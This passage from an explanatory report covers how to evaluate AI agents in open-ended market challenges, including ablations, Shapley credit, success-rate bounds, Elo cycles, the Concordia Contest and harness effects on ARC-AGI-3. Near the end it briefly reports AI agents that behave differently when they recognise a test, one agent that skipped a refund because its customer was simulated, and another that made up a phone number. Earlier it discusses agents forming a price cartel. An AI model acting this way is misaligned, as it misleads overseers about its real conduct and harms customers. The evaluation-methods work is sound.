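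The examiner can separate the two by counting the customers' gains and losses too. The shared van makes the agents £90 better off and nobody worse off. The cartel's gain comes from the customers, and if higher prices drive some of them away, the market as a whole loses. The examiner could also rerun the market with messages allowed but prices fixed at their level without messages. This would remove the cartel's gain but keep the saving from the van. If the gain fell from £90 to £30, most of it probably came from prices, although fixing prices could also block something useful, such as a discount for people who order from both shops.

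Messages might also help for reasons unrelated to their content, for example because each one prompts the agent to review its plans. To check this, the organisers could replace every message with one of similar length from a different game. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt mention stress tests that delay or corrupt messages to see whether a group of agents keeps working. Such tests can also help locate the source of a gain. If the result stays at 90 when every message arrives a day late, the agents weren't relying on the messages being up to date.

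In the Arena, the organisers could do only some of this themselves. ARIA or its contractors will run the engine that hosts the challenges, so they could presumably close a message channel or fix a price. But they couldn't remove the memory from an agent that runs on a contestant's computer, so they might have to make such reruns a condition of receiving a prize.

### Dividing the credit among several parts

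Removing one part at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent has a web search tool and a file of past prices, and uses them to save £60 on an order. The tools may be substitutes, or each may be useless without the other:

| Tools available | Saving if they are substitutes | Saving if each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £0 |
| Web search only | £60 | £0 |
| Past prices only | £60 | £0 |
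| Both | £60 | £60 |

If the tools are substitutes, removing either one doesn't reduce the saving, and an examiner might conclude that neither matters. If each tool works only with the other, removing either one loses the whole £60 saving, so the two losses add up to twice the total.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a fairer division in 1953. The parts are added one at a time, and each part's share is the amount it improves the result when it joins, averaged over every possible order. The shares always add up to the total gain. If two tools are substitutes, the first to join earns £60 and the second earns nothing, so each gets £30 on average. If neither tool is useful without the other, the first earns nothing and the second earns £60, so each again gets £30.

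So the Shapley values are the same in both cases, although only one involves composition. To tell the cases apart, the examiner can take the saving with both tools, subtract the saving with each tool alone and add back the saving with neither. The result is −£60 for substitutes and +£60 for tools that need each other. This resembles the difference between redundancy and synergy, but it comes from experiments rather than from watching the agent.

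The cost of testing every combination grows quickly, because *n* parts have 2^*n* combinations. ARIA divides the agents it wants to fund into four components, which gather the user's requirements, negotiate, work out a secure protocol and report back to the user. That makes 16 combinations. At five runs each and $1,000 a run, roughly what the iPhone app test cost, testing them all would cost $80,000. Ten parts would have 1,024 combinations and cost over $5 million to test.

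Researchers can test fewer combinations by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which parts are added. Twenty random orders of ten parts need at most 182 combinations, though the results are less precise. Some combinations also make no sense to test. For example, an agent with no way to negotiate can't reach a deal, so it is often better to replace a part with a simple version than to remove it. ARIA adds that builders may merge its four components, in which case researchers couldn't remove just one.

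Shapley values also depend on the rivals. Past prices may be worth £30 against a supplier with regular pricing habits and nothing against one that changes its prices at random. The examiner therefore has to use the same rivals in every run, which means saving copies of them.

### Moving to a new setting

If the agent in the opening example really combined its capabilities, it should also get discounts from a different supplier whose contract is in another format and whose goods spoil in the cold. The examiner should predict both the success rate and how removing each input would change it. If removing the sensor log reduced the agent's success from 60% to 10% with the first supplier, it should cause a large drop with the second one too. If the agent does just as well with the second supplier without the log, it is probably getting its discounts some other way.

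If the agent fails in the new setting, what it learned may apply to only one supplier, or the new supplier may refuse all discounts. The examiner could test whether success was possible by giving the same task to a person or to an agent known to be able to do it.

### Practising on puzzles with a known answer

All these methods can produce errors, and in an unstructured challenge nobody has the answers needed to count them. ARIA's "crypto-emergent" challenges could help. These structured puzzles test whether agents can discover for themselves that cryptography would be useful and then apply it properly. In the private-list puzzle, for example, the hidden best answer is private set intersection. Other puzzles might be based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, or on calculations with encrypted data.

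ARIA wants to use these puzzles to test agents. Examiners could also use them to calibrate a detector, meaning whatever mix of readers, scores and reruns they plan to use. Experts who know the answer would first label a set of sessions. The set would include sessions in which the agents worked out a sound protocol themselves, and others in which the harness told them which protocol to use, so the builder had planned the combination.

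The set should also include near misses. For example, two agents might compare their lists by exchanging a hash of each entry, a code that is easy to compute from the entry but hard to reverse. This looks like cryptography and finds the entries the lists have in common. But if the entries are phone numbers, either agent can hash every possible number and work out the other's whole list. An examiner who counted every mention of a hash as success would misjudge these sessions.

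The detector would then receive the transcripts without the labels. Say that 40 of 100 sessions contain a real, unplanned solution, and the detector flags 34 of them along with 6 of the other 60. It detects 85% of real cases and has a false alarm rate of 10%. If it later flags 16 of 100 sessions in a business challenge, and the error rates stay the same, the best estimate of the true share is (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.08, or eight sessions. About seven of the flags would be real and nine would be false. If it flagged only 10 sessions, false alarms alone could account for all of them.

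Examiners can also use the puzzles to check their intervention methods. Private set intersection takes a lot of calculation, so removing an agent's ability to run code should almost eliminate the sound solutions. If an ablation doesn't show this drop, the examiners should look for a mistake in their method or another way the agents could run code.

The detector's error rates may well change in the business challenge, where transcripts are longer and the plans less familiar. A model that reads transcripts might do well on the puzzles only because it responds to words like "encrypt". The organisers could test for this by adjusting the detector on private-list sessions, then trying it on puzzles based on zero-knowledge proofs, and then on ARIA's unfamiliar games, which need not involve cryptography. If the detector gets much worse at each stage, its error rates on the puzzles would be a poor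 guide to the business challenge.

For a fair calibration, the organisers would also have to write new variants of the puzzles and keep the answers private until the agents had finished. ARIA names private set intersection as the winning strategy in its published thesis, so later models may have read the answer in training. An agent that remembers it can still combine cryptography with negotiation, but it hasn't discovered that cryptography would help.

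## How much can a few expensive runs show?

If an agent runs a workshop for a month without help and makes an honest profit, that one run proves the result is possible with that harness, those suppliers and those rivals, even if later runs fail. A failed month proves much less, because the agent might have succeeded on its next attempt.

One success is still weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Statisticians usually look for the lowest success rate that would give the observed result at least a 1-in-20 chance. An agent with success rate *p* succeeds in a single run with probability *p*, so this one-sided 95% lower bound is 5%.

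The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the success rate *p* after repeated failures. The chance of five failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^5, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. An agent that fails all five runs may therefore still have a success rate of almost half.

| Result | Lower bound on success rate | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 5% | 100% |
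| 0 in 5 | 0% | 45% |
| 3 in 5 | 19% | 92% |
| 5 in 5 | 55% | 100% |
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 14% |

An organiser would need 59 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent's success rate is below 5%. At $1,000 a run, roughly what the iPhone app test cost, that comes to $59,000.

A low success rate can still matter. A thief whose agent succeeds once in 20 attempts can run it 20 times, which gives a 64% chance of at least one success. But if 20 teams each try once and only the successful ones publish, an agent that nearly always fails will probably look capable. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate per dollar, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts, alongside the best result.

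### Ten agents in one market

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and have the same success rate. Runs are not independent when the agents share a market. If ten shops all sell ice cream in a cold month, they may all lose money because of the weather, so their losses are closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

If *m* agents share a market and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, they provide about as much information about how well such agents do on average as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

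Competition can also push agents' results in opposite directions. If ten agents each run a shop on a street with enough customers for only one, one shop will survive however skilled the agents are, so the 10% survival rate reflects the street's demand rather than the agents' ability.

Organisers can get independent results by running several separate markets, assigning agents to them at random and counting each market as one run. A shared market does help in comparing two agents, since both faced the same cold month. But the winner may be better only against those particular rivals.

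### Rankings that go in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the other, so no ranking of the three can predict the winner of every match. Real programs can form such cycles too. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports one among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%.

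The usual way to rank players is Elo, a rating system from chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that people also use it to rank chatbots. Each player has a rating *r*, and the predicted chance that player *i* beats player *j* depends only on the difference:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

In Elo, a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. Because Elo gives each player only one number, it can't represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. It predicted the wrong winner in two of the three Go pairings.

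Elo ratings also depend on which agents enter. Suppose Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock, each 99% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, all three agents get the same rating. Now a second team enters a copy of Scissors. Rock has two easy opponents and Paper has two hard ones, so Rock's rating settles about 90 points above the average and Paper's about 90 below. The ratings now imply that Rock has a 74% chance of beating Paper, although Rock still loses to Paper 99% of the time.

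This could happen in ARIA's Arena without cheating, because teams may copy last season's winner. A team could also cause it deliberately by using other names to enter copies of an agent it beats.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to solve this problem. It is based on a hypothetical game in which two players each choose a mix of entrants, and a random member of one mix plays a random member of the other. The method finds a mix that no other mix beats on average, choosing the most even one if there are several. Each entrant's score is its average result against that mix.

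In the example with one Scissors, each agent makes up a third of the mix. With two, each Scissors makes up a sixth, and Rock and Paper still make up a third each. All the agents score zero in both cases, so adding the copy doesn't change the scores. If one agent beats all the others, the mix consists of that agent alone.

When Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of this to 20 players on 54 Atari video games, the human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than humans partly because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

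But Nash averaging can change abruptly. In one of their examples, a tiny change in the results raises one agent's share of the mix from half to all of it. This is a serious drawback when organisers have only a few runs, because luck alone can change the results by more than that tiny amount. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks and doesn't let users give important tasks more weight. Social choice theory offers an alternative that treats each task as a voter ranking the agents.

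Nash averaging also suits markets poorly, because it needs one side's gain to be the other's loss, and two shops in a cartel can both gain. Organisers could run markets with two shops and record only which one earned more, but then an agent could win by ruining its rival instead of making money.

### Where the cycles are

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that cycles are most common among players of middling skill. If height represents skill and width represents how many strategies beat each other in cycles, the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. There are few ways to play extremely badly or extremely well, and many in between. Weaker players can win because their style happens to suit the opponent, but style matters less than skill among the best players.

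The cycles in the middle can be very long. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains one with at least 2^1000 strategies. Their proof relies on players being able to make many moves before either has lost the chance to win. A strategy can use those moves as a code to identify itself, recognise its opponent's code, and then win or lose on purpose. Such strategies can be designed to produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a huge cycle. The proof shows that the rules of Go allow this, but people wouldn't play these strategies.

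Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in all nine games they tested. *JiangJun* (2023) found it again in over 10,000 records of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform.

If the Arena had this shape, rankings from its first season would be the least reliable, because most agents would still be in the wide middle. Their order might settle as they improved. Agents would also need to be tested against many different styles, since beating one mediocre opponent might reflect only a lucky match-up. However, the theory covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and nobody has shown that it applies to a market.

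### Testing agents with strangers

A team can tune its agent to the opponents it practises against. To check whether the agent has learned anything more general, organisers can hold back some opponents until the final test or use cross-play, in which agents from different teams play each other.

Melting Pot, a 2021 test for agents trained by reinforcement learning, covered situations in which players' interests partly conflict. It kept the rules of each game separate from the population of other players, so researchers could test an agent with unfamiliar players. Its successor for language models was the Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest.

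The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could call it only a limited number of times. The teams wrote only the harness, so a richer team couldn't win by paying for a better model.

The agents played in five kinds of text-based story. They haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played social games on a reality show. In some tests, the entrant's agent controlled most of the characters and the organisers supplied the few others, to test whether the agents would keep cooperating when they met outsiders. In other tests, the entrant's agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the customs of the rest.

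Teams had two months to practise on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-back scenarios with unfamiliar characters. The average score was about 43% of the theoretical maximum, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during practice, which suggests that these teams had fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios.

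Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline. The model sometimes produced meaningless output, though, and is very weak by current standards, so newer agents may not have the same weaknesses.

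The five best agents by Elo and the baseline then played each other in a final:

| Agent | Held-out test, by Elo | Final, by Elo | Final, by three voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1st | 6th | 4th |
| fluffyagent | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| super_agent | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| cgcal | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16th | 5th | 6th |

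The leader, megamind, finished last by Elo in the final. This is less surprising than it looks, because megamind had led the eventual winner, cgcal, by only 24 points. Under the Elo formula, that lead gave it a 53% chance of beating cgcal.

The ranking method mattered almost as much as the opponents. Smith and colleagues also ranked the held-out results in four other ways, and cgcal finished anywhere from joint second to 13th. In the final, all the methods gave the same top three. This makes cgcal's win more convincing, but only against that group of opponents.

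### When the harness changes the score

The Concordia Contest kept the model fixed and let the harness vary. In September 2026, ARC Prize did the same with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its Standard harness treats every company's models alike and keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs:

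| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but this hardly affects the comparison, because Astra scored higher with no reasoning and the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

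OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that turning on the two memory features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The old harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests support its point that memory matters.

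ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Each suits its purpose, but it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

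Arena teams can choose both their model and their harness, so a ranking will compare whole systems. That is useful to someone who wants to buy the best system. To find out whether a new model is better, a researcher would have to test the old and new models in the same harness, ideally in more than one.

Giving every agent the same budget isn't enough. In the table, Astra cost almost twice as much in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with maximum reasoning, and scored much lower. A spending limit might therefore stop one agent halfway through a task and leave another unaffected, depending on their settings. Organisers could report results at several spending levels to show whether more money would have changed the outcome.

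### Help, new rules and agents that recognise a test

Whether human help counts against an agent can be a matter of judgement, as the iPhone app test showed. Preparation is also help. Before that test, Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight hours setting up the accounts and software and did two practice runs to fix faults. An agent that had to do all this itself might have done worse.

Rule changes make it hard to compare seasons. Suppose the best agent earns £4,000 in the first season and a new one earns £5,500 in the second, after the organisers have added a cheaper supplier. If they run the old agent under the new rules and it earns £5,000, the new agent is only £500 better. This check requires a working copy of the old agent, which the organisers may not have if a company has withdrawn the model behind it. Internet access can also make seasons harder to compare, because agents may find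 advice that wasn't there a year earlier, perhaps including accounts of the previous season.

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, partly because capable models can often tell when they are being tested anyway. They argue that this awareness is mostly a problem for tests of alignment, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test.

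For the same reason, the Arena's profit scores are easier to trust than its security scores. Recognizing that it is in a contest won't by itself earn an agent real money, but it can lead the agent to follow its security policies more carefully than it would elsewhere. Recognition can also make an agent behave worse, as when Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because its customer was simulated.

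What organisers tell an agent about the test can also have side effects. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. They suspect that this encouraged it to make up a phone number instead of asking for one. Organisers could measure such effects by randomly varying the briefing between otherwise similar runs.

### What should a report of a run disclose?

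In their survey, Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of costs alongside results. They make six recommendations:

1. Say which capability the test measures and what a success would show.
2. Allow help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how people gave it.
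3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags unusual actions.
5. Do practice runs first.
6. Report the cost.

Being clear about what is being judged can prevent a lot of pointless argument. When Claude agents wrote a compiler, some people admired how much they had done in a few days, while others complained that it was worse than a professional compiler. Both could be right, because one group was judging the agents' progress and the other the quality of the product.

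Publishing logs lets other people check the claims about a run, though it doesn't make the run repeatable. In a market, the logs would have to cover the rivals too, because an agent's clever purchase may have been a response to a message that appears only in a rival's records.

A report on an unstructured challenge should also give the number of separate markets and include every failed or abandoned run, because otherwise readers can't calculate the bounds on the success rate. It should list the entrants, say which ones share a model or harness, and publish the result of every pairing if there is a ranking. It should also give the version of the rules, any change to a harness during the run, the spending limits, what the agents knew about the test, and any signs in the logs that they recognised it.

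Readers also need to know where the result might not hold. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for test environments that make clear which real-world conditions their conclusions apply to. If an agent made a profit for a month in the Arena, the organisers might report that it faced six rivals, four of them running on the same model, and that many customers visited out of curiosity. A shopkeeper on an ordinary street could then see that the agent hasn't yet been shown to make a profit from customers who only want to buy something.
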